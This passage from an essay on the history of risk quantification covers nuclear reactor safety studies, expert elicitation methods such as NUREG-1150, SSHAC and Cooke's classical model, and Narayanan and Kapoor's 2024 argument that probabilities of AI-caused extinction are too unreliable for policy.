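*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) avoided this by defining risk as a "set of triplets". Each triplet consists of something that can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each row of the event tree becomes a triplet once somebody adds an estimate of the deaths. The risk is the whole list, so a reader can see whether the danger comes from common small accidents or rare large ones. Kaplan and Garrick also added a catch-all scenario for everything not on the list, which has the same weakness as adding "something I have not thought of" to one of Savage's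 tables.

They also separated two meanings of "how likely". They used "frequency" for how often the scenario would happen in a long run of similar reactors, real or imagined, and "probability" for how confident somebody is about that frequency. An analyst can then give a probability for each possible frequency of core melt, instead of a single figure such as once in 20,000 reactor-years.

| Possible core-melt frequency per reactor-year | Analyst's probability that this is the right one |
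|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.2 |

The average of the three frequencies, weighted by their probabilities, is about 1 in 7,800. Nearly four-fifths of it comes from the last row, which the analyst thinks is probably wrong. Quoting only the most probable value, 1 in 20,000, would hide this.

Kaplan and Garrick called this format the "probability of frequency". It combines Hacking's two sides of probability, with chance in the first column and belief in the second. Like de Finetti's theorem, the format does not supply the starting numbers in the second column. Two analysts can agree that a frequency of 1 in 2,000 is possible but give it probabilities of 0.2 and 0.02, and each number is only a record of what that analyst believes. Regulators who wanted better grounds for such numbers turned to formal procedures for questioning experts.

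A frequency here also requires a class of similar reactors. Rasmussen's team refused to multiply its figure by the 1,000 reactors some people expected in 2000, because later designs would be different and probably safer. Von Mises had the same difficulty deciding which men were like Mr. X.

### Real, statistical, predicted and perceived risk

Risk analysts of the 1970s also divided risks into real, statistical, predicted and perceived ones, a division usually credited to a 1976 article by Chauncey Starr, Richard Rudman and Chris Whipple. Roughly, real risk depends on what eventually happens, statistical risk comes from existing records, predicted risk comes from models, and perceived risk is how dangerous something seems to people.

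Statistical risk matches the frequency estimate, and predicted risk matches the model estimate. Perceived risk does not match the judgment estimate, because it refers to the public's intuitions, such as a passenger's idea of the danger of flying, and not to specialists' conclusions. An engineer's opinion that 5 per cent of pump failures strike both pumps therefore fits none of the categories, although it determines most of the predicted risk. The fourth category is real risk, which the other three are estimates of.

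The division therefore makes specialists' numbers look more objective than they are. In *The Risk Game*, Slovic objected to contrasting experts with the public in this way. He argued that an engineer's estimate for a nuclear accident rests on a model whose structure is subjective and whose inputs depend on judgment. Kaplan and Garrick had similarly complained that the phrase "perceived risk" implies that an absolute risk also exists. They thought anyone who tried to pin down the absolute risk would end up with somebody else's perceived risk.

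Slovic went further and denied that real or objective risk exists. One of his examples is American coal mining between 1950 and 1970, when deaths from accidents fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee. A government that needs a certain amount of coal will prefer the first measure, and a union leader will prefer the second. The example shows that choosing a measure involves values, but not that the facts are subjective, because anyone can check both rates. His remark about judgment in the inputs is a better argument, and it applies mainly to rare accidents, where later counts are unlikely to correct the judgment.

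Weinberg thought that setting a limit on risk was a political decision even when the risk was known. The United States, for example, had chosen a speed limit of 55 miles an hour over 50 without any elaborate weighing of lives against time. For risks that nobody can measure, he suggested setting some limits without estimating the harm. Everyone receives radiation from rocks and from space, and the amount varies from place to place. A regulator could allow any additional dose smaller than that normal variation. He put the variation at about 20 millirem a year in the continental United States, close to the limit of 25 that already applied to the nuclear fuel cycle. The rule assumes that the natural dose is acceptable, whatever damage it does.

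Doses can be compared this way because instruments can measure them. Rasmussen's team had made a similar-looking comparison when it said that, with 100 reactors operating, an accident killing 1,000 or more people was as unlikely as a meteorite strike killing that many. But no instrument measures the probability of either event, so the team had to calculate both.

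## How expert judgment became accepted evidence in nuclear and earthquake studies

The Reactor Safety Study broke one question that nobody could answer from records into thousands of smaller ones about valves, pumps and operators. Where records could not answer these either, engineers relied on opinion. Bedford and Cooke (2001), in *Expert opinion*, trace the study's failure rates to unstructured surveys of experts, and they trace IEEE Standard 500, a 1977 guide to the reliability of electrical parts in nuclear power stations, to the same kind of source. Rasmussen's team, which carried out the study, described its rates as experience from other industries that specialists had adjusted. A single rate can fit both descriptions. Suppose a valve in a coal-fired station fails once in 1,000 demands, and a specialist thinks that steam and radiation would make it fail between 2 and 20 times as often.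 The estimated rate for a reactor accident is then 2 to 20 failures per 1,000 demands, which is about as uncertain as the specialist's opinion, however good the original count is.

Others reused these figures. According to Bedford and Cooke, the International Atomic Energy Agency's database and risk studies of chemical plants in the Netherlands and on Canvey Island in England credited most of their data to the same two sources. An analyst who found similar rates in all of them could easily mistake one set of opinions for several independent confirmations. Later readers can also check little in an unstructured survey, because nobody has to write down what each expert knew or how much the experts disagreed.

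### Criticism of the 1987 draft

In the 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated the risks of five American power stations in a successor to Rasmussen's study. The NRC published a first draft in February 1987 and received 55 letters of comment, totalling about 800 pages. Three committees also reviewed the draft, and Rasmussen sat on one of them. The final version, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), is usually called NUREG-1150 after its serial number.

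According to the NRC's published replies, one of the four main complaints was about how the staff had obtained expert judgments. Critics wrote that the procedure was not rigorous, that some judgments had no sound basis, and that experts should keep to their own fields. Some argued that if nobody had measured a quantity, experts should not guess at it and analysts should leave it out of the uncertainty analysis.

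The staff replied that a lack of data is often why a quantity adds so much to the uncertainty. The staff had the stronger argument, because a quantity that analysts leave out of the uncertainty analysis still needs a value in the model. They would then be treating what they knew least about as if they knew it exactly.

The staff also argued that analysts need judgment even when they have data and computer models. In 1987 Sandia National Laboratories tested a scale model of a concrete containment building by slowly raising the pressure inside it. Organisations in the United States and abroad predicted where the model would fail and at what pressure, and only one prediction came close. Analysts then had to judge what this result implied about similar calculations for real buildings.

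### From a question to a distribution

The NRC and its contractors designed a formal elicitation of expert judgment for the second draft of NUREG-1150, which came out in June 1989. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, they were responding to criticism of both the Reactor Safety Study and the 1987 draft. One question for the experts was how much pressure the containment building at the Surry nuclear plant could withstand before it failed.

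Analysts first chose the questions, which they called issues. An issue had to be very uncertain and important to the risk, with no widely accepted data on it. The issues included Surry's failure pressure and the amount of hydrogen that a melting core would produce. Time and money limited the number of issues, so laboratory specialists and project staff estimated the less important quantities.

The NRC then set up seven panels of three to ten experts, each including people from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors. Specialists in decision analysis taught the experts to express their knowledge as probabilities and warned them that people tend to be overconfident. The experts practised on questions whose answers they could look up in an almanac. For example, if someone gives 90 per cent ranges for the lengths of twenty rivers, about two of the true lengths should fall outside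 them.

At a first meeting, researchers and power station staff presented the evidence, sometimes for several days. The experts then had one to four months to work on the issues, and the analysts encouraged them to break each issue into parts and run their own calculations. At a final meeting, the experts explained their methods to one another but did not reveal their numbers, because people in a group may unconsciously change their answers to fit in.

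Each expert then gave judgments in private, usually to one interviewer who knew how to elicit probabilities and another who knew the engineering. Experts gave probabilities for a range of failure pressures instead of a single value. For example, an expert might say that the building had a 5 per cent chance of failing below 95 pounds per square inch, an even chance below 125, and a 95 per cent chance below 155 (invented figures). The analysts wrote up the expert's distribution and reasons, and she checked what they had written.

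Finally, the analysts averaged the distributions, giving every expert equal weight. If three experts put the probability that the building would fail below 120 pounds at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the panel's figure was 0.4. The NRC used equal weights because many studies had found that this simple method performed best.

The averaged distributions went into the risk model. As in the Reactor Safety Study, a computer repeated the calculation with different values for the uncertain quantities, 200 times for Surry. This time the values came from Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each distribution into 200 equally probable slices and draws once from each. Exactly ten of the 200 runs therefore used a failure pressure from the lowest 5 per cent of its distribution, whereas purely random draws might have produced four or seventeen. Because many of the inputs were subjective, the NRC wrote, the distributions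 for core damage and risk "must also be considered subjective".

The reviewers of the second draft thought the new procedure was much better. A committee under Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory called it a significant advance, because safety studies rely heavily on engineering judgment and often hide it. But the committee preferred calculations with well-tested computer programs. For example, experts had said that cooling equipment would fail 70 to 80 per cent of the time once its surroundings became hotter than its rated limit. The committee would have liked someone to calculate how hot the equipment itself would get. It also worried that a second panel might give different answers, and the NRC's staff shared this concern.

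The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, was harsher, writing that "with insufficient information there can be no experts". It had also learned that the budget could pay for only about a fifth of the panel members. The rest came from the NRC's own staff or from organisations with NRC contracts, which the committee thought had biased the selection. Its remark about experts is right in that training can teach people to state their uncertainty honestly but cannot give them knowledge. However, the remark is a stronger objection to the averages than to the ranges. If people who know little about a quantity all give wide ranges for it, a reader learns how little anyone knows, but learns almost nothing about the reactor from the middle of those ranges.

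### Two studies of the same earthquakes

Nuclear power stations also have to withstand earthquakes. According to NRC guidance, federal regulations require an analysis of the uncertainty in the earthquake a station must survive. The usual method, probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, gives the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed each of a series of levels. An analyst needs to know where earthquakes can start, how often they happen, how strong they can be, and how shaking weakens with distance. Strong earthquakes are rare in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, so there is little evidence on any of these points there, and experts interpret it differently.

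In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each completed a large study of the region. *Recommendations for PSHA* (Budnitz, Apostolakis, Boore and colleagues, 1997) reported that the studies' mean hazards differed significantly at most eastern sites, but their medians differed much less. According to the NRC, individual experts within each study also differed significantly.

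An example with invented figures shows how means can differ so much when medians do not. Suppose each study asks five experts for the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a certain level.

| Study | Five experts' answers (chances in 100,000) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 1, 2, 3, 4, 90 | 3 | 20 |

The last expert's estimate in the second study accounts for nine-tenths of the study's mean. The sponsors of the 1997 recommendations warned that strict equal weighting can let a single outlier dominate the result in this way.

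The median isn't necessarily the better figure. If each expert has a one in five chance of being right, then the mean, 20 in 100,000, is the correct probability to act on. The median would be the same whether the last expert's answer were 5 or 5,000. But the mean gives his answer a weight of one-fifth only because the panel has five members. If the organisers invited five more experts who answered like those in the first study, the mean would fall from 20 to 11.5, although nobody had learned anything new about earthquakes.

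The sponsors and users of the two studies could not fully explain the gap, so the NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), led by Robert Budnitz. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) reports that the committee deliberated for four years before publishing its recommendations. The committee concluded that many of the worst pitfalls lay in how analysts organised a study and used its experts, rather than in the earth science.

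SSHAC wanted a study to represent the range of interpretations that the informed technical community could support, and how much credibility each deserved. It did not expect experts to reach a consensus, and it denied that a complex question had one correct interpretation. An expert may act as a proponent, who defends a particular model, or as an evaluator, who weighs all the models, including his own. SSHAC thought confusing these roles was a common source of trouble. In the example above, the fifth expert may have answered as a proponent while the other four answered as evaluators.

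The committee described four levels of study. At the simpler levels, a person or small team called the technical integrator reviews the evidence and represents the community's views. At the fourth and most expensive level, a facilitator leads a panel of experts in debating the question and is responsible for combining their answers. The experts first evaluate the competing positions, then advise the facilitator on how to represent the views of the whole community. If the discussion works, it should be fair to weight the experts equally by the end. If one expert's position still distorts the representation of the community's views, the facilitator may give it less weight.

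For NUREG-1150, the NRC's analysts kept the experts' numbers private to prevent conformity, while SSHAC had the experts challenge one another so that no one would hold an extreme view because of a misunderstanding. A panel of the National Academies thought SSHAC's most important message was that careful choice of experts and skilful facilitation improve a study.

Giving an outlying expert less weight is reasonable if the discussion shows that he made an error, but harder to defend if he is outnumbered and nothing more. Few others shared Karen Clark's estimate for Hurricane Andrew, but it proved better than the alternatives. Analysts who set out to represent a community's views will also reproduce its mistakes.

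The NRC later issued practical guidelines for the two most elaborate levels. It then replaced those guidelines and the 1997 recommendations with an update that drew on about 15 years of studies and also covered the simpler levels. Its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) adapts the same approach to questions other than earthquakes.

### Cooke's classical model

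Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, wanted each expert's weight to depend on demonstrated performance. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, described expert judgment as "just another type of scientific data", which analysts should be able to test. They explained that single best guesses, which older methods such as Delphi collected, are hard to test because a best guess doesn't show how uncertain the expert is, and because the size of an error depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose one expert guesses 0.001 when the true value is 0.0001, and another guesses 0.02 when it is 0.01. The second expert's error is about 11 times larger if measured by subtraction, but the first expert was wrong by a factor of ten and the second by only a factor of two.

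Cooke's method, known as the classical model, avoids this by asking for percentiles. Experts answer a set of seed questions, to which the analyst knows or will soon know the answers and the experts do not. For each question, they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four bins, and a well-calibrated expert should find the true values falling into them in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts the actual proportions, s, over N questions and measures how far they are from p:

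I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄).

I(s, p) is zero if the proportions match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least this badly. For a reasonably large N, the analyst can find C by comparing 2N × I(s, p) with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

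An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information. For each question, the analyst takes a background range wide enough to hold all the experts' answers and works out the share r of it that lies in each of the expert's four bins. The information score is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ) over the bins, averaged over the questions. It is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is then

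weight = C × information if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise,

where α is the cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs, scores the resulting combination as if it were another expert, and keeps the one that does best. Cooke also proved that, with a cut-off, an expert who wants the largest possible weight does best in the long run by stating his real beliefs.

Suppose Clara and Daniel each answer 20 seed questions. On a background range from 0 to 100, Clara's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are typically 30, 50 and 70, and Daniel's are typically 45, 50 and 55. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, the expected numbers of true values in the four bins between and outside these percentiles are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

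| | Clara | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration | 0.97 | 0.006 |
| Information | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| Calibration × information | 0.54 | 0.011 |
| Share of the weight, no cut-off | 98% | 2% |
| Share of the weight, cut-off at 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

Daniel's answers are about three times as informative as Clara's, but his calibration score is about 1/160 of hers, so Clara gets nearly all the weight. If she gives a probability of 0.10 that a containment building will fail at a certain pressure, and Daniel gives 0.60, equal weighting gives 0.35. The classical model gives 0.11 without the cut-off and 0.10 with it.

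The weights can be sensitive to a few answers. If two of the eight true values that fell outside Daniel's ranges had fallen inside, one from below and one from above, his calibration score would have risen from 0.006 to 0.10. He would then have passed a cut-off of 0.05 and received about 26 per cent of the weight.

The seed questions also have to resemble the real ones, because a person who can predict how quickly dust settles on grass may know little about how concrete cracks. Knight saw the same problem in judging a businessman by his record in a different field. In a joint European and American study of nuclear accidents in the 1990s, research institutes in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands helped to develop seed questions. Good seed questions are hardest to find for events that nobody has observed, where analysts most need to know which experts to trust.

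### Measurement, belief or argument

Clara's 0.10 and Daniel's 0.60 are degrees of belief. Cooke and Goossens took the subjective interpretation as their core theory, and they acknowledged that, in Savage's theory, one person's probability is as good as another's. The reason for preferring Clara's comes instead from the seed questions, and it is based on a frequency, how often the truth fell inside her ranges.

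It is less clear whose belief a combined figure expresses. Neither Clara nor Daniel thinks the probability is 0.35, and a SSHAC facilitator tries to represent a community's views rather than his own. In Savage's theory, a probability must be the belief of someone who would act on it. A regulator can adopt the panel's figure as her own, but she then needs a reason to trust the panel and the method used to combine its answers.

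Engineers also disagreed about what the final result of a safety assessment meant. Some treated a core-melt frequency as a physical property of the plant, which analysts measure with more or less error. *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* published an exchange on the question in 1988. In a 1990 *Science* article, the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis, later a member of SSHAC, argued that the subjectivist theory was the right one for safety assessments. Analysts have to combine expert opinion with test results and operating records, and they can do this with Bayes's rule if all the probabilities are degrees of belief. Past failures then count as evidence, and people can have beliefs about the long-run failure rate, much as in de Finetti's theorem.

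This fits how analysts work, but it creates a problem for licensing. If a standard allows one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years, a plant meets it using an analyst's probability of 1 in 20,000 but fails it using a critic's probability of 1 in 5,000. People who live near the plant may reasonably ask why the analyst's belief should decide whether it meets the standard.

Watson (1994), in *The meaning of probability in probabilistic safety analysis*, accepted that it is useful to treat the probabilities in a safety assessment as physical measurements, especially when comparing plants with standards. But he argued that this interpretation is inconsistent with all the standard philosophical theories of probability. The frequency theory requires a long series of similar plants, which does not exist, and the subjective theory defines probability as the analyst's degree of belief, which is not a property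 of the plant. Watson proposed keeping the subjective theory and treating a safety assessment as a tool for argument rather than an objective representation of the truth.

Watson thought that this made the choice of experts and the validation of models less of a problem. An argument needs only a panel whose reasoning others can examine and challenge. NUREG-1150 suited this use well, because its analysts could change an assumption and quickly recalculate the whole risk. But a critic can use a different panel and get a different number, and Watson's proposal does not by itself settle which argument is better. It also fits poorly with numerical standards, since a regulator who asks whether a plant is above or below a limit is treating the estimate as a measurement. The Kouts committee recommended caution with any estimated core-damage frequency much below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because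 analysts might have missed human errors or outside causes such as fires.

### What the regulator accepted

In 2024, the NRC's staff wrote that expert elicitation is a workable alternative when collecting more data or building a model is impractical, but not a substitute for collecting data. A panel evaluates and combines existing knowledge and does not necessarily create new knowledge. The staff should aim to represent the views of the technical community, including how widely they vary. The experts have to work from the same evidence, defend their judgments in workshops and document their reasons, and other specialists review the process.

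The NRC has used estimates elicited from experts in many of its decisions. Experts estimated how often pipes of different sizes would break, and the NRC used the estimates to choose a threshold for a proposed revision of its rules on emergency cooling. The Department of Energy used expert elicitation to support its estimate of the probability of volcanic events at a proposed nuclear waste repository.

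Expert judgment could count as evidence, but it was not treated as a measurement and could not replace one that an applicant could have made. The staff were strictest about systems such as those that shut a reactor down in an emergency. If an applicant's evidence about such a system was inadequate, the reviewer was supposed to ask for more information rather than fill the gap with judgment. The staff did not address how much weight a panel's judgment should get against other kinds of evidence, which they considered part of the broader subject of decision-making under uncertainty.

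## The 2024 division into inductive, deductive and subjective estimates of AI risk

American nuclear regulators came to accept the judgment of expert panels where nobody could collect better data. People who work on AI safety often put a probability on a much larger risk, human extinction caused by AI, and hope that governments will act on that number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that these judgments are too unreliable for that purpose and highly misleading.

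Narayanan and Kapoor appealed to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argued that somebody who offers odds on a horse race need not explain them, because anyone can ignore the odds. But a government that restricted the open release of AI models would burden companies and individuals who may doubt the danger, so it would have to give them reasons. If it relied on a forecaster's probability, the forecaster would have to supply those reasons.

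### Three ways to convince a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor thought a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic in only three known ways, each of which requires the two to share some assumptions that neither can prove. An inductive estimate starts from past observations. A car insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, such as those in the same city, and can narrow the group by age or type of car. Analysts choose the group by intuition, and the choice matters more when past cases are less like the new one. Past coin tosses are a very reliable guide to future ones. For car accidents, they suggested, a different set of data might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which insurers can accept. Political events are harder to classify. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, noted that people could classify a Greek exit from the euro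 as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought extinction from AI had much less precedent than any of these. Others had compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these cases provide no evidence about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it. They thought most of the uncertainty was about those two questions.

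A deductive estimate follows from a model of the world that both people trust. The example given is Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Adventure of the Six Napoleons", in which Sherlock Holmes realises that a thief is smashing busts of Napoleon because one of six contains a jewel. Before a stakeout, Holmes puts the chance of catching the thief at two-thirds. Counting can produce this figure if three busts were empty and the thief has just smashed a fourth. The jewel was equally likely to be in any of the three that remained, so there is a one-third chance that he has found it and a two-thirds chance that he will go on to the next house. Holmes needs no records of earlier thieves, but the thief's behaviour must be predictable in every other respect.

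Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that physics and records of small impacts give a usable probability for a catastrophic asteroid strike. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance. Researchers have tried to predict how much computing power an AI with general human abilities would need by assuming it would perform about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this assumption far weaker than those used for asteroids, and it does not address whether people would lose control of the AI.

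A forecaster with a good model must also allow for the possibility that the model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had explained why this matters so much for catastrophes. An expert who calculates the probability of an event X really gives its probability on the assumption that the argument A behind the calculation is sound. The rules of probability then require

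P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the calculation gives 1 in a billion, the argument behind it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 if the argument is flawed. The chance that the argument is flawed and the event happens is then 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure. Nearly all of the final probability comes from two numbers that are not results of the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that forecasters who allow for such errors must end up guessing. Taken strictly, this would make every estimate of a very rare disaster a guess, including the asteroid estimate that they accepted.

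Without past cases or a trusted model, only subjective estimates remain, which Narayanan and Kapoor described as guesses based on the forecaster's judgment. They argued that such an estimate still needs an inductive or deductive basis, and that calling it subjective only spares the forecaster from explaining that basis. They allowed that people often reason well without being able to explain their reasoning, and that a record of accurate forecasts can then replace an explanation, but they argued that no such record is possible for extinction. They also read the written reasons of participants in a large forecasting tournament. Few used quantitative models, and some speculated, for example, that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident.

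### What they conceded

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agreed with the blogger Scott Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. Their objection, which they called empirical, was that existing forecasts are unreliable and lack justification, and they accepted that this could in theory change. They also described the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree. Richard von Mises, by contrast, would have said that human extinction from AI has no probability, because it belongs to no series.

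They limited the objection to public policy. They thought forecasting extinction was acceptable as an academic activity, and possibly helpful to companies and other private decision makers. They wanted forecasters to explain their process and evidence, not to stop publishing. They also approved of forecasting milestones, such as scores on particular tests or effects on the economy, because forecasters can demonstrate skill at predicting these. Satisfying every reasonable doubter seemed less important to them when a government was only preparing for economic disruption. The justification they required therefore depended on how much the policy would burden people as well as on the kind of estimate.

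They recommended policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they opposed restrictions on AI development. In a note, they placed the burden of proof on people who use high estimates to argue for limits on freedom, and set aside the reasons estimates might be too low.

According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment, the burden of justification does not fall on only one side. The paper compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. People who manage risk often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, and they cannot avoid this when they must choose and doing nothing is only one of the options. On this view, a government that leaves AI development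 alone also needs a reason. Sorting estimates into three kinds helps show how each number is supported, but it cannot settle the disagreement over who has to justify a choice.

### Earlier divisions that resemble it

Narayanan and Kapoor named no source for their division. Its terms resemble those used in insurance courses. *Risk in our society*, an undated set of university slides, defines objective probability as a long-run frequency that people can determine "by deductive or inductive reasoning", and subjective probability as an individual's estimate of the chance of loss. A 2012 management blog post, *chance of loss*, uses a coin toss as its example of deduction and calls the result an a priori probability, as Knight did. In *Principles of Risk Management and Insurance*, Rejda and McNamara (2016) ask students to explain the difference between objective and subjective probability.

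In the insurance version, deduction and induction are two ways of finding an objective probability, while the subjective probability is what somebody happens to think, which may depend on age or education. Narayanan and Kapoor put all three on the same level, as ways of persuading a sceptic, and did not claim that the first two find an objective value. The shared vocabulary does not show that they borrowed from the insurance version, since "inductive" and "deductive" are common words.

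Tonn and Stiefel (2013) had also sorted methods of estimating the probability of human extinction, though for other reasons. In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, they divided several methods, from asking people for a number to building networks of linked probabilities, into traditional and innovative ones. They assessed them on criteria such as effort, transparency and credibility with policymakers, and recommended combining the methods.

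*Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) is a closer match. It discusses extrapolating from data sets, modelling, and eliciting expert opinion, which correspond closely to frequency, model and judgment estimates. It also distinguishes the purposes a probability can serve. Predicting a disaster well enough to weigh costs against benefits requires an accurate figure. Setting priorities may require only a ranking, and getting different groups to cooperate may require only a bound that they all accept.

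According to Rowe and Beard, some well-known figures were never meant as best estimates. Martin Hellman deliberately understated the probability of nuclear war so that more people would take his figure seriously. The economist Nicholas Stern chose his probability of human extinction to give the highest discount rate on future generations' welfare he thought anyone could justify. Anyone who puts such a figure into a cost-benefit analysis is misusing it, however good the evidence behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason for keeping some probabilities out of policy.

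Two years later, in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox sorted the methods into four families: analytical arguments, models, individual or averaged opinions, and structured group procedures. They now counted extrapolation from past data as a kind of modelling, because it assumes that past events follow some regularity that will continue. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, which introduces a reply to their work, counts ten methods in their survey. It adds that past events cannot supply a probability for the most severe catastrophes, because these have never happened.

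The analytical family does not clearly fit any of Narayanan and Kapoor's three categories. Its main method is the doomsday argument, which estimates how long humanity will last from our position in human history. If we are equally likely to be anywhere in that history, we are unlikely to be in its first 5 per cent. The reasoning is deductive and uses no records of past extinctions, but few sceptics would accept its starting assumption. Different versions give probabilities of extinction ranging from less than 2.5 per cent over the next 5,100 years to 20 per cent over the next century.

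Beard and colleagues found that 45 per cent of the 66 sources they reviewed relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source that discussed AI. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that figures for AI risk are based on judgment. But Beard and colleagues recommended more structured expert elicitation, and found that estimates from models can differ as widely as people's judgments. Two analyses of whether laboratory research on influenza might cause a pandemic used the same simple model, and their results were more than seven orders of magnitude apart.

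### Five divisions compared

The table compares the 2024 division with four earlier ones. Knight, like Narayanan and Kapoor, made personal judgment the third category, but the other authors placed it elsewhere.

| Division | What it sorts | Do the categories differ in kind or degree? | Standing of personal judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli (1713): a priori, a posteriori | Grounds: ways of finding the number of cases | In kind | No category of its own |
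| Knight (1921): a priori, statistical, estimate | Grounds: how uniform a class of cases people can form | In degree | Third category: lacks a valid class of cases, but business depends on it |
| Savage (1954): objectivistic, personalistic, necessary | Interpretations of probability | In kind | Savage's own view: every probability is personal |
| Starr, Rudman and Whipple (1976): real, statistical, predicted, perceived | Mostly grounds, plus the risk that people are estimating | In kind | No category for specialists' judgment; "perceived" means the public's impressions |
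| Narayanan and Kapoor (2024): inductive, deductive, subjective | Justifications offered to a sceptic | In kind, though reference classes fit better or worse by degree | Third category: cannot convince without an inductive or deductive basis, or a relevant track record |

The 2024 division most resembles Knight's, which also relies on judgment when people have no usable class of similar cases. But Knight's manufacturer bears the loss himself if his expansion fails, so he can reasonably act on an opinion he could not defend to anyone else. A government that restricts people's work imposes losses on them, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor could distrust the kind of estimate that Knight considered a normal part of a manager's job.

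### How the words changed

Narayanan and Kapoor called estimates based on frequencies inductive, but these are closer to Carnap's statistical probability than to his inductive probability, or degree of support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* treats frequencies and Carnap's inductive logic as separate topics. Carnap's inductive probability that the standby pump will fail tonight depends on all the evidence: the records of similar pumps, the state of its parts, the wet winter and the odd noise in spring. An inductive estimate in the 2024 sense would use only the records. Someone can therefore agree that no reference class exists for extinction from AI and still hold that the evidence supports one conclusion more than another. Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that past breakthroughs and catastrophes offer qualitative insights is compatible with this view.

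The "deductive" category combines two kinds of estimate that earlier writers kept apart. Holmes's two-thirds comes from counting equally likely cases, as with Bernoulli's dice and Knight's a priori probabilities. An asteroid calculation or a reactor fault tree uses a physical model with measured or estimated inputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, deduction alone can never support a judgment about something that might have been otherwise, such as a weather forecast. It only rearranges what the premises already contain. So "deductive" describes the step from the premises to the number, and the premises need support from elsewhere.

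Rowe and Beard describe a fault tree by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum with six conditions that must all hold before a superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe. The calculation multiplies the probability of each condition, given that the earlier ones hold. If an analyst gives each a probability of 0.3, the result is about 0.07 per cent, while 0.5 produces 1.6 per cent and 0.8 produces 26 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but a sceptic who doubts the six inputs has no reason to accept any of the results. Narayanan and Kapoor blamed the failure of deductive estimates on a lack of theory. Anyone can draw a fault tree, but the estimates lack premises that a sceptic would accept.

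The meaning of "subjective" has also shifted. Savage applied the word to every probability, including one based on thousands of records, and many risk analysts still do. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), a subjective probability expresses an assessor's uncertainty and can draw on statistics, direct experience and models, so statistics and models are possible inputs to it rather than alternatives. Narayanan and Kapoor used the word for a number whose basis the forecaster has not shown. If an engineer combined the pump's records with a fault tree and announced her degree of belief, her estimate would be subjective in Savage's sense, but Narayanan and Kapoor would call it inductive and deductive as long as she showed her work.

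The 2024 division differs most from earlier ones in its test. Savage required a person's choices to be consistent with one another, and Cooke checked experts against questions with known answers. Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether a reasonable doubter would have to accept the number. A forecaster who puts extinction at 10 per cent can meet Savage's requirement without passing this test. Whether an estimate passes also depends on the doubter. The fault tree for the pump will convince an engineer who accepts that the pump's start signals fail independently, but not one who has seen both cables in the same duct. The nuclear regulators accepted some panels' opinions because they accepted the procedure that produced them. Narayanan and Kapoor's test therefore rules out only judgments that give a doubter nothing to examine and no relevant record to trust.

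### Measures other than probability

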